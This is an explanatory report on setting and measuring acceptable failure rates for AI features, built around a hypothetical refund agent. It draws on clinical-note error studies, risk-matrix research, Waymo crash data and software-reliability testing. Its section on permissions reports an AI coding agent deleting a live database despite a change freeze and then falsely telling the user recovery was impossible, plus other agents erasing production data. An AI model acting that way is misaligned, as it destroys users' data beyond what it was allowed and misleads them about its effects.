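Asgari and colleagues also graded actual errors. They had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, write clinical notes from transcripts of medical consultations, most of them practice consultations between real doctors and actors. They ran 18 experiments with 25 transcripts each, mainly to compare instructions and ways of organising the work. Fifty doctors helped check the notes, with two comparing each note with its transcript, sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settling their disagreements. An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

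| Type of error | Sentences checked | Sentences with the error | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented content | 12,999 in the notes | 191 (1.47%) | 84 (44%) |
| Omitted content | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 (17%) |

An invention was more than twice as likely as an omission to be major, but omissions were so much more common that they still made up about three-quarters of all major errors. A team needs to know both how often each type occurs and how bad it tends to be to work this out.

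The rates look low partly because they are per sentence. The average note had about 29 sentences, so every 100 notes contained roughly 42 invented sentences and 82 major errors, counting both inventions and omissions. The averages also combine good and bad versions of the system. One version, which extracted a list of facts before writing the note, produced 25 major inventions in 25 notes. One of the two best versions produced two major inventions and no major omissions.

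All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, and they were testing instructions for the company's own product. GPT-4 is also well behind current models. No doctor treated a patient using these notes, so "major" describes the harm an error could have caused.

A newer audit found that such errors persist in commercial products. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three AI note-writing products and collected 565 notes. AI models searched the notes for errors, and other AI reviewers tried to refute each one. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. A physician co-author checked 21 of the surviving errors and upheld 20, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample.

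Some of these errors would be hard for a later reader to notice. Two of the products described physical examinations that could not have happened, because the consultations were by telephone. In another case, a patient with chest pain answered a question about allergies, but the answer was inaudible on the recording. The note listed an aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

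Fox and colleagues graded 77% of the surviving errors as critical, meaning they would plausibly change a clinical decision or affect safety. In the GPT-4 study, about 19% of errors were major. Fox and colleagues had already filtered out most of the trivial errors, so the higher share doesn't show that AI errors have become four times as severe. Severity grades also depend on who assigns them. When the physician graded 20 test items on the written scale, 70% of the grades matched the reference exactly, and the rest were one level off. The refund team should therefore have two people grade the same sample to see where they differ.

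### Why risk scores mislead

Many teams then combine severity and frequency into a single score. In FMEA, they traditionally score each failure from 1 to 10 for how often it occurs, how severe it is and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the scores to get a "risk priority number". Suppose the refund team scores clumsy replies 9 for occurrence, 2 for severity and 5 for detection, and scores leaked addresses 2, 9 and 4. The clumsy replies total 90 and the leaks 72, so the team would improve the agent's tone before protecting customers' addresses.

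The problem is multiplying the scores, which are ordinal. They rank failures but don't measure how far apart they are. A severity of 9 is worse than a 2, but not necessarily four and a half times as bad. The occurrence scale in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* runs from rates below 0.01% to rates above 5%. If a team scores the two ends as 1 and 10, a failure that is at least 500 times as frequent gets a score only ten times as high.

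A risk matrix has similar problems. It is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other, and each cell has a priority, often shown as green, yellow or red. A mathematical analysis in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. They can give the same rating to very different risks, or a higher rating to the smaller of two. Two people may also give the same risk opposite ratings, because they have to judge the categories for themselves. Many people still believe that the ranking reflects an underlying numerical one, according to Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009).

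Cox also showed that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when frequent failures tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Suppose a team divides its matrix at a 50% chance per month and a cost of $500. A failure that is low on both counts gets a low priority, and one that is high on one count gets a medium priority:

| Failure | Chance per month | Cost | Priority | Expected loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
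| A | 70% | $50 | Medium | $35 |
| B | 40% | $350 | Low | $140 |
| C | 10% | $650 | Medium | $65 |

The matrix gives failure B the lowest priority, even though B has the largest expected loss. It ranks B wrongly against both of the other failures, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time on average. This matters for the refund agent because its failures follow the same pattern, with many clumsy replies and few leaks.

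The two AI safety papers above that grade harm also use matrices. In Asgari and colleagues' matrix, the "medium" likelihood category runs from 10% to 60%, so errors in one note out of nine get the same rating as errors in half the notes. Cox names a military standard as one reason risk matrices are popular, and Khlaaf's risk assessment template takes its matrix from a later edition of that standard.

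People also find matrices hard to read. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) describes randomised experiments with 2,699 participants. According to a summary by the Winton Centre at Cambridge, where several of the researchers worked, members of the public who used a common type of matrix got only 7 of 18 comparisons between risks right. Participants also preferred actions that moved a risk from one colour to another, even though the colours are only labels. People who were good with numbers were the most likely to show this bias.

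*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) concludes that organisations should replace matrices with actual quantities and probability distributions. Practitioners say matrices still help to rank work. Julian Talbot (2018) accepts that they can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use them, but finds that they keep workshops focused and start discussions that are sometimes more useful than the rating. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* says they quickly show senior managers which issues matter most without overloading them with detail. Cox himself advises using matrices with caution and explaining the judgements behind them.

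The practitioners' reply is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the mathematical objection. The refund team can use a matrix to decide what to look at on Monday, when a wrong ranking means a delay of a few days, but not to judge whether a failure is rare enough to accept. To judge that, the team has to keep the estimated rate and actual consequences of each failure, such as $50 for a wrong decision, and never let an improvement in the agent's tone offset a leak. The four severity levels are ordinal too, so the team can use them to sort failures but shouldn't do arithmetic with them.

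### An agent's permissions set its worst case

Tests show what an agent tends to do, but the worst it can do depends on the systems it can reach and what it is allowed to do there. In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025), drawing largely on his social media posts, reported that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, even though he had declared a freeze on all changes.

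The freeze was only an instruction. It may have made a deletion less likely, but the agent still had the access to delete the data, so the worst case did not change. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the earlier version. He recovered the data himself, but if he had believed the agent, he might have lost it for good.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". The company responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones and improving its tools for restoring data. It also began work on a planning-only mode for the agent. The separation limits what a mistaken command can destroy, whereas a more strongly worded freeze instruction would have left the agent's access unchanged.

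Similar incidents have followed. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* describes an agent that deleted PocketOS's live data in April 2026. The hosting service let a single command erase the data and its backups without confirmation, and the agent had an access token that worked across environments. PocketOS began rebuilding what it could by hand, but according to later reports, the data was recovered. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server that erased a finished season of television. Reporters pick out dramatic cases, so these incidents show how much damage an agent can do but are weak evidence of how often it happens.

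Whether the last row of the failure table applies to the refund agent depends on the agent's permissions. If the lookup tool can return thousands of records at once, one mistaken request can expose them all. Limiting it to one record at a time means a single mistake affects only one customer, though a repeated mistake could still affect many. Similarly, if the payment tool allows any amount, the agent could misplace a decimal point and refund $5,000 instead of $50. The team should grade the worst thing the agent could do with each tool, even if the agent has never done it in a test.

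### Harm from a system that works as intended

Replit's agent did something its user had forbidden. An agent can also cause harm while doing exactly what its designers wanted, so Khlaaf argues that checking whether a system works as intended is not a safety assessment.

Khlaaf's argument uses two definitions from engineering. A requirement describes what a system should do to satisfy the people who commission or use it. Safety means preventing the system from harming people, property or the environment, even when it meets all its requirements. Much work on AI safety concerns alignment, which means making a system's goals and behaviour match human values. Khlaaf classes alignment as a kind of requirement because it describes what people want from the system. In her view, developers who treat alignment as safety can neglect the separate job of asking who might get hurt.

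Suppose the shop wants its agent to answer customers' questions about their orders quickly and accurately. A man logs in to an account he once shared with his ex-wife, who has moved to get away from him. He asks where the replacement lamp went, and the agent finds the right order and gives him her new address. The shop's check on record lookups doesn't stop it, because the order belongs to the account he is logged in to. A reviewer who compared the answer with the shop's instructions would find nothing wrong, but the agent has put the woman in danger, which is intolerable harm on the scale above.

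The shop could add a rule against revealing new addresses, and checking that the agent follows it would then be part of checking its intent. Khlaaf's framework allows for this, since safety requirements come out of the risk assessment. But somebody has to think of the ex-husband before anyone can write the rule, and testing the agent against its existing instructions won't reveal that risk. Researchers who count preventing harm among the goals of alignment would define the boundary between alignment and safety differently, but they would still need to look for harms that the instructions don't mention.

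To make that search manageable, Khlaaf borrows the idea of an operational design domain from self-driving cars. It describes the conditions in which a system is meant to work. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. Without such a description, she argues, a general-purpose AI model has too many uses for anyone to assess its risks. The shop might specify household goods, orders under $500 and messages in English. The team can then look for hazards within those conditions, considering each group of users and each kind of data. It can also ask what the agent will do outside them, such as when somebody writes in Polish or tries to return a $2,000 wheelchair.

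Khlaaf's position paper doesn't test whether teams find more hazards when they use the method. It also doesn't explain how to estimate the likelihood of each hazard, which Khlaaf considers an open problem for AI systems.

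## How is an acceptable failure rate worked out?

Once the shop has sorted its agent's failures by severity, it has to decide how often to accept each kind. It could work out what it can afford, compare the agent with the staff it replaces, divide the total failures it would accept in a year by the number of requests, or find out what customers and the public will put up with. For the refund agent, these methods give limits ranging from one failure in ten requests to less than one in a million, so the choice of method matters far more than the precision of the arithmetic.

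### What the company can afford

The cost method finds the failure rate at which the agent stops saving money. If the agent gets a share *p* of its decisions wrong, the average cost of a request is:

- Agent: 1 + 50*p* dollars
- Staff: 5 + 50 × 0.02 = 6 dollars

The two are equal when *p* is 10%. In general, the limit is the staff's error rate plus the saving per request divided by the cost of an error:

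0.02 + (5 − 1) ÷ 50 = 0.10

At that rate, the agent would make 10,000 wrong decisions a month, five times as many as the staff. The shop would spend $600,000 either way, so on this calculation it would have no reason to prefer the staff.

The calculation includes only the company's losses. When the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the shop keeps money it owes the customer. Suppose each wrong decision also costs the customer $30 on average, in lost money and wasted time. Including those losses raises the cost of an error to $80 and lowers the limit to 7%.

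Counting more of the harm in the cost of each error lowers the limit, but never below the staff's error rate, as long as the agent is cheaper to run and its errors cost the same as theirs. This is because the formula starts from the staff's error rate and adds an allowance for the saving. Even if every error cost $5,000, the limit would be 2.08%.

The $50 average may also change once the agent is in use. If customers find a phrase that gets them refunds they aren't owed, they will reuse it and ask for larger sums. If the agent's average error costs $100 while the staff's still costs $50, the break-even rate falls from 10% to 5%.

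Google uses a related calculation to decide whether an improvement in availability is worth the cost. Engineers describe a service's availability in "nines", so 99.9% is three nines and 99.99% is four. In Google's example, a service earns $1 million, every request is worth the same, and the team is considering adding a fourth nine. The extra 0.09% of successful requests would bring in $1,000,000 × 0.0009 = $900, so the improvement is worth making if it costs less than $900.

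For the refund agent, reducing wrong decisions from 2% to 1% would prevent 1,000 errors a month and save $50,000. Halving the rate again from 0.2% to 0.1% would save only $5,000. Each further halving saves less and usually costs more, so at some point the company has no financial reason to continue. Google can make this calculation for its advertising business because it knows how much money each failed request loses. Google says the calculation is harder where reliability doesn't translate simply into revenue, and an error involving a customer's home address has no known dollar value.

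### No worse than before

Under the baseline method, a team accepts the feature only if it fails no more often than whatever it replaces. For the refund agent, the limit is 2%, or 2,000 wrong decisions a month. This method takes better account of customers than the cost method, since the average customer is no worse off than when staff decided the requests. The shop also doesn't have to put a price on a wrong refusal.

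But an average can stay the same while some people do much worse. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 requests come from customers who are writing in a second language, and that staff get 2% of decisions wrong for everybody:

| Customers | Requests | Staff errors | Agent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing in their first language | 90,000 | 1,800 (2%) | 900 (1%) |
| Writing in a second language | 10,000 | 200 (2%) | 1,000 (10%) |
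| All | 100,000 | 2,000 (2%) | 1,900 (1.9%) |

The agent meets the limit overall, but for customers writing in a second language it makes five times as many errors as the staff do. To prevent this, the shop has to apply the limit to each group separately and collect enough cases from the smaller groups to measure their error rates.

An average can hide a new kind of failure in the same way. A clerk who looks up one order at a time is very unlikely to send a customer thousands of other people's records. If the agent can do that, its lower rate of wrong refunds does not make up for it, and the staff's past errors provide no useful number to compare that risk with.

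The baseline limits only the error rate, so the number of errors can still grow. If instant decisions lead people to request twice as many refunds, an agent with a 2% error rate will make 4,000 wrong decisions a month instead of 2,000.

### Waymo's record and the freeway ban

Driverless cars offer an unusually good test of the baseline method, because police forces have recorded human crashes for decades. By June 2026 the cars of Waymo, a robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities:

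| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Over that distance, Waymo's cars would have had 841 more injury crashes at the human rate. The company counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. It gives more weight to human crash rates in the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and it raises the human injury figure to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that last adjustment, Waymo would still have had roughly three-quarters fewer injury crashes.

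Independent researchers reached a similar result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is funded by insurers, found in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. The reduction was 81% for crashes with injuries, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026).

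The measured reduction in crashes depends heavily on the human baseline, which varies by city. In Waymo's data, its cars' injury crash rate is 90% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 65% lower in Los Angeles. Waymo's own rates in the two cities are close, at 0.67 and 0.86 injury crashes per million miles, while the human rates are 6.71 and 2.49. The cars look better in San Francisco mainly because human drivers crash more there.

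The result also depends on which crashes are counted. Waymo's largest reduction in injury crashes was in San Francisco, but when the institute counted all crashes worth reporting to the police, the reduction there was 35%, compared with 76% in Phoenix. In Austin, Waymo's cars crashed 4% more often than human drivers, though Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) notes that the sample was small. A refund team can expect similar variation if it compares its agent with staff by country or type of product.

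Both comparisons leave out freeways. Waymo built its human benchmarks from data on other roads, and its driverless cars did not use freeways during the period the institute studied, as Auto Service World points out. The company began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025.

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo had already paused its freeway rides in May. In June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen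 earlier cases in which its cars entered closed work zones.

The department cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo said that the Highway 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions, and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". It has also stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets. To resume the rides in California, it must show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

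A supporter of the baseline method could object that nobody was hurt. The department's stated reasons, as Paoletto and Potter report them, include no comparison with how often people drive into closed lanes. If Waymo's cars are as much safer than human drivers on freeways as they are on city streets, the ban will cause more injuries than it prevents. The published comparisons can't show whether this is the case because they include no freeway driving.

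The regulator had good reasons to act without a baseline. Road crews work on foot in these closures, so a single mistake could kill several people. Waymo had also tried to fix the problem, but it came back, which suggests that the company did not yet understand the cause. Because its cars share software, a situation that misleads one is likely to mislead others, as when three entered the same closure. An accident rate from city streets is little help in judging these risks. The equivalent for the refund agent would be if wrong refunds fell but the agent kept opening strangers' records after a fix.

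Waymo uses the crash comparison only to check decisions it has already made about whether its cars are safe enough. Before releasing new software, the company reviews it against twelve criteria. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes this review as an assessment of the risk that would remain after the release. The criteria cover stated requirements, performance in the places where the cars will operate, known risks, and monitoring to catch new ones. Waymo explains that "no single metric or methodology" can evaluate safety on its own (quoted in CleanTechnica, *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy*, 2025). Waymo (2025) also acknowledges that the industry has not agreed on how a company should show that it is ready.

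When the company tests how well its software avoids collisions, it compares the software with a model of a driver who is unimpaired and already looking at the danger. This is a stricter baseline than the average driver. The average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or reading their phones, so software can beat it and still crash where an attentive person would not. The refund shop could likewise compare its agent with an experienced clerk who has time to read the whole request. If such a clerk gets 0.5% of decisions wrong, an agent that gets 2% wrong is no worse than current practice but makes four times as many mistakes as the clerk.

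### Dividing a total

For rare and serious failures, a team can start from the number it could accept in a year and divide. Suppose the shop decides it can accept an average of at most one data leak a year. The agent handles 1.2 million requests a year, and the team has found five ways a leak could happen, such as a mistaken lookup or a customer pretending to be someone else.

- Limit for all leaks: 1 ÷ 1,200,000 = 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ per request
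- Limit for each route: 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ ÷ 5 = 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per request, or about one in six million

British officials derived the one-in-a-billion limit for aircraft in the same way. An agent can have a very high success rate on a test report and still miss a limit set this way. If the shop's agent leaked once in 50,000 requests, it would handle 99.998% of them without a leak, but its leak rate would be 24 times the shop's limit. Whether any team can confirm a rate of 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ by testing is a separate problem.

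The shares don't have to be equal. Impersonation may be hard to prevent, while a conventional program can block almost all mistaken lookups, so the shop might allow 0.6 leaks a year from impersonation and 0.1 from each of the other four routes, which still adds up to one. The method works even if the routes are related, because expected numbers of leaks can always be added. It fails if the team has missed a route, because that route would have no share of the total and nobody would be watching it.

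At a limit of one leak a year on average, the shop has only a 37% chance of a year without leaks and a 26% chance of two or more, assuming leaks happen independently. To have a 90% chance of a year without leaks, it would need an average of about 0.1 a year, or one leak in roughly 11 million requests. Managers who say they can accept one leak a year should therefore make clear whether they mean an average or a maximum. The limit per request also has to fall as the business grows, because twice as many requests at the same rate produce twice as many leaks.

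The main weakness of the method is that it doesn't supply the total. Aviation officials could start from an accident record, but the shop simply chose one leak a year. For AI systems that governments regulate, Levy and Perl (2026) propose in *Bounding the Black Box* that a public authority first fix the acceptable probability of failure and the conditions in which it applies, and that statisticians then test whether a system meets it. They describe the authority's decision as a value judgement and argue that current practice confuses it with the engineering. Separating the two tasks is useful inside a company too, because an engineer who has just measured three leaks a year will be tempted to decide that three is acceptable. The method also doesn't determine who is entitled to choose the total when the addresses belong to other people.

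A regulator can set separate limits for failures of different severity. The US nuclear regulator requires operators to keep the risk of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 a year and the risk of a large radioactive release below 1 in a million, according to Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*. A reactor at the first limit could meet the second only if no more than one in 100 cases of core damage led to a large release. The shop could likewise set one limit for opening the wrong record and a much lower one for showing it to a customer. Engineers could then use the two limits to work out how often the safeguards must stop a wrongly opened record from being shown.

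### When a small rate means many people

Totals matter even more for a product with hundreds of millions of users. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people a week.

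The 0.15% measures how often the situation arises, not how often ChatGPT responds badly. OpenAI also tested an updated version of its GPT-5 model on difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, and judged that 91% of the responses met its standards, compared with 77% for the previous version. Multiplying the 9% that fell short by 1.2 million would overstate the number of bad responses, because the company chose hard cases for the test. But even if ChatGPT failed only one in every 1,000 of these people, it would fail 1,200 people a week when a bad answer could do the most harm.

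Across all users, that failure rate would be 1.5 in a million, and a report on overall quality would show a success rate of 99.99985%. A team can avoid being misled by setting the limit for the people at risk, here as a share of conversations with signs of suicidal planning, and writing down how many people the limit allows the product to fail. Writing down the number helps because managers may approve a limit of "one in 1,000" but refuse the same limit when it is stated as "1,200 people a week".

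### What users and the public accept

People may want a machine to do better than the person it replaces. If users would accept the feature only when it makes a fraction *r* fewer errors than the baseline, the limit is:

(1 − *r*) × baseline

Suppose the shop surveyed its customers and found that most would accept an agent that made 75% fewer errors than staff. The limit would then be 0.25 × 2% = 0.5%, or 500 wrong decisions a month.

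Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, measured how safe Americans want self-driving cars to be in three studies. In one, they asked 1,745 people how much safer than the average driver a ride-hailing car would have to be before they would ride in it. Half answered for a self-driving car and half for a human driver. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than average. At higher levels of safety, such as 75% or 90% fewer accidents, participants were less willing to ride in a self-driving car than with an equally safe human driver.

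The researchers found two causes. People dislike leaving a decision to an algorithm, even one as good as a human, and they overrate their own driving. The median participant thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everybody drove as they did, and participants who rated their own driving more highly demanded more from the cars.

In the third study, Shariff and colleagues tried to correct this overconfidence. They told about half of 1,925 participants that most people wrongly believe they are better than average. These participants then rated their own driving lower, at about the 61st percentile on average instead of the 73rd. They also became less demanding of human drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars did not change significantly. Across the study, participants on average wanted a human driver to be safer than 68% of drivers and a self-driving car to be safer than 79%.

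These answers were about cars that hardly anybody had ridden in. Shariff and colleagues warn that real behaviour could differ substantially, and note that passengers often relax soon after getting into a self-driving car. Potter reports that Waymo now offers driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas, so some people accept them. But people who choose to ride in a Waymo are not a representative sample of the public, and the cars have a far better safety record than the "10% safer" that most participants rejected.

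Demanding too low a failure rate also does harm. Shariff and colleagues cite an estimate by Kalra and Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that introducing self-driving cars when they are 10% safer than average would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting until they are nearly perfect. The estimate assumes that people would use the cars. Shariff and colleagues argue that many would not, and that early accidents could put the public off for years. Both arguments may be right. If so, a team has to consider what people will accept, even when it thinks those people are mistaken.

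The kind of failure matters to people as well as the number of failures. In an experiment by Koehler and Gershoff that Shariff and colleagues describe, participants chose between a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working and one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. People willingly chose the first, though it was about twice as likely to fail them, because they react especially badly when something meant to protect them harms them. Customers may feel the same about a shop that asks for their address to deliver a lamp and then gives the address to a stranger.

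When nobody's safety is at stake, a company can often work out how much failure users will accept without surveying them. Google sets availability targets by considering what users expect, whether they pay, and what competitors offer. After buying YouTube in 2006, it gave the site a lower target than its products for businesses, because YouTube was growing quickly and new features mattered more. A team can change such a target if users leave. But failures can also affect people who never agreed to use the product, such as a road worker in a construction closure that a robotaxi enters.

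### Which method applies to which failure

The four methods give very different limits, so the shop needs a rule for choosing among them. The more serious the harm, and the less the shop can do to repair it, the less weight it should give its own savings.

| Severity | Example | Method that sets the limit | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuisance | A clumsy reply | Cost, adjusted for what customers put up with | Fix it when the fix costs less than the annoyance |
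| Recoverable loss | A wrong decision on a refund | Baseline, overall and for each group | 2%, or lower if customers demand it |
| Serious harm | One customer sees another's address | Division from a total | 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ per request, shared among the routes |
| Intolerable harm | The agent sends out thousands of records | Division from a much smaller total, after removing the access that makes it possible | For example, 8.3 × 10⁻⁹ per request |

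Cost is a reasonable guide for nuisances because the shop bears most of the harm itself, through repeat messages and lost customers. But customers share the loss from wrong refund decisions, and they had no say in the switch from staff to an agent. The shop can therefore use a cost calculation to choose a limit below 2%, but it should not use its savings to justify making more errors than before.

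For leaks, the baseline serves as an extra check. If staff leaked one record every five years, an agent that leaked one a year would meet the shop's total but expose customers to five times as many leaks, so the shop should use the lower figure. In general, when two methods apply to a serious failure, a company should use the stricter limit.

The table's limit for intolerable harm corresponds to one mass leak in 100 years. No plausible test could show that the agent meets that limit, so the practical step is to change the lookup tool to return one record at a time. If the shop could not do that or make a mass leak nearly impossible in some other way, it should not give the agent access to the records.

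Public opinion can justify making any of these limits stricter but not looser, because customers may accept an agent without knowing how often it fails or whose data it exposes.

### Limits that conflict

Meeting one limit can make it harder to meet another. If the shop asks customers for more proof of identity before the agent opens a record, fewer impostors will get through, but some customers with valid claims will fail the check and lose their refunds. Suppose the stricter check prevents three leaks a year but wrongly blocks 300 valid refunds a month. If the agent was already getting 1.9% of decisions wrong, the check would raise that to 2.2%, which is over the limit for wrong decisions.

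AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, advises customers on this situation in *RAIRC04-BP02 Consider trade-offs between release criteria*. It recommends listing which measures conflict, setting a limit for each, and recording the final thresholds and the reasons for them. In one example, a team puts privacy first and accepts lower accuracy, as long as the accuracy stays within acceptable bounds. AWS also includes conflicts between harms and benefits, such as a safeguard that makes the product less useful.

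The refund shop could keep the stricter check and send customers who fail it to a clerk. If the clerks resolve nearly all of the 300 cases correctly, the failure rate for the agent's decisions stays close to 1.9% and the leaks still fall. At $5 a case, this costs $1,500 a month. Two limits often conflict because the budget is too small to meet both, and a team using AWS's list of measures will see this only if it includes cost as one of them.

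AWS tells teams to reconsider thresholds that conflict. This is sensible while a team is still designing the feature, but after a failed test it can become an excuse to raise whichever limit the agent missed. The written reasons for each limit help prevent this. If the shop recorded that it chose 2% because staff achieve 2%, anyone who wants to raise the limit to 2.2% has to explain why customers should now be worse off.

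### Improving after the limit is met

Google's engineers aim to exceed an availability target, but "not by much", because extra reliability takes time they could spend on new features. Treating the target as a maximum as well as a minimum makes sense for brief outages. Where there is danger to life, Britain's ALARP duty requires a company to keep reducing the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", even after the company has met the limit.

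Even Google's own cost calculation supports improving the refund agent beyond its limit. Suppose the agent gets exactly 2% of decisions wrong, which meets the limit, and a better way of retrieving the returns policy would prevent 500 errors a month. The improvement would cost $10,000 a month and save the shop $25,000, so a team that stopped at the limit would forgo $15,000 a month and let those errors continue. The limit is the error rate above which the agent may not operate. Whether to improve an agent that is below it depends on what the next improvement costs and how much harm it prevents.

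The case for reducing leaks is stronger, since the shop can't undo them. If a $2,000 change to the lookup tool would halve the remaining leaks, the shop should make that change even if the agent already leaks less than once a year. ALARP's bias towards the people at risk is appropriate whenever a company causes harm that other people suffer.

The baseline should also change as the agent improves. Once the agent's error rate has fallen to 1%, an update that raised it to 1.9% would still beat the staff's 2% but would nearly double the number of wrong decisions. The shop should therefore compare each new version with the one it replaces and keep 2% as the upper limit.

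## How can a team measure how often its feature fails?

The refund shop now has a limit of 2% for wrong decisions, based on its staff's record, and a limit of 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ per request for data leaks, based on allowing one leak a year. To find out whether the agent meets these limits, the team has to run it on a sample of requests, grade the results and estimate how often it fails across all requests. A few hundred cases can be enough to check the limit on wrong decisions, but a test for leaks would need millions.

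### What a clean test shows

If the agent decides all 150 test requests correctly, its failure rate may still be above zero, because an agent that fails once in 1,000 requests would usually pass the same test. The team can only rule out failure rates high enough to make a perfect score unlikely.

If the agent fails on a share *p* of requests, and the requests are independent, the chance that it gets *n* of them right in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is the 95% upper bound, and it satisfies:

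(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If 150 cases produce no failures, the bound is 3 ÷ 150 = 2%, which is just low enough to support the shop's limit. To support the leak limit, the team would need 3 ÷ (8.3 × 10⁻⁷), or about 3.6 million, requests without a leak, which is three years of traffic.

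A good agent can also easily fail a test that requires 150 cases without an error. An agent that gets 1% of decisions wrong, half the 2% limit, has only a 22% chance of passing. The team could instead test 1,000 requests and accept up to 12 wrong decisions. An agent exactly at the limit would then pass about 4% of the time, and one with a 1% error rate would pass about 79% of the time. The team has to choose the number of requests and the number of allowed errors before testing. If it keeps adding cases until the result looks good, it will pass bad agents more often than it intended.

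The cases also have to be independent. Fifteen complaints reworded ten times each do not make 150 trials, because an agent that misreads one version of a complaint will probably misread the others.

The result depends on the definition of failure too. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates how many failures users will meet by multiplying a model's measured failure rate by the expected number of queries. It notes that models with similar benchmark scores can differ by a factor of ten or more in expected failures. It repeats the estimate with three definitions of failure, from harmful outputs alone to a broad one that includes gibberish. The refund team should decide before the test whether a correct refund with a wrong explanation counts as a failure.

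### The limits of testing

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long such testing would take for an aircraft system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The system would fail about once every 10 billion hours. Seeing one failure would take more than a million years on average with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Even then, a single failure would give only a rough estimate of the rate.

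Butler and Finelli also examined whether a team could reduce testing time by fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. One experimental program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

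These figures are for software that handles about ten inputs a second. Butler and Finelli accept that testers can confirm very low hourly failure rates for a system that receives few inputs and processes them quickly. If a system needs only one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls to 16 days. The refund agent is closer to this case, since the shop can run many copies at once. But somebody also has to check whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it. At $1 a request, the agent's 3.6 million test cases would cost $3.6 million to run. If a clerk took as long to check a case as to decide it, checking would cost another $18 million. The total, $21.6 million, is as much as the agent would save in four and a half years at $4 a request.

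*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why the last improvements take so long. It analyses failures from tests of a command and control system whose programmers fixed each fault as they found it. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the system's current average time between failures. After 130 failures, the ratio was about 70. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so the ones that remain are harder to find, and removing each of them helps less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

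A fix can also introduce a new fault. According to Littlewood and Strigini, a team can become confident that a fix hasn't done so only by running the software for a long time without seeing a failure from the fix. This is a bigger problem for an AI agent than for conventional software, because changing one sentence in the agent's instructions can affect its answer to any request. Cases the agent handled without failing before the change are therefore weak evidence about the agent after it.

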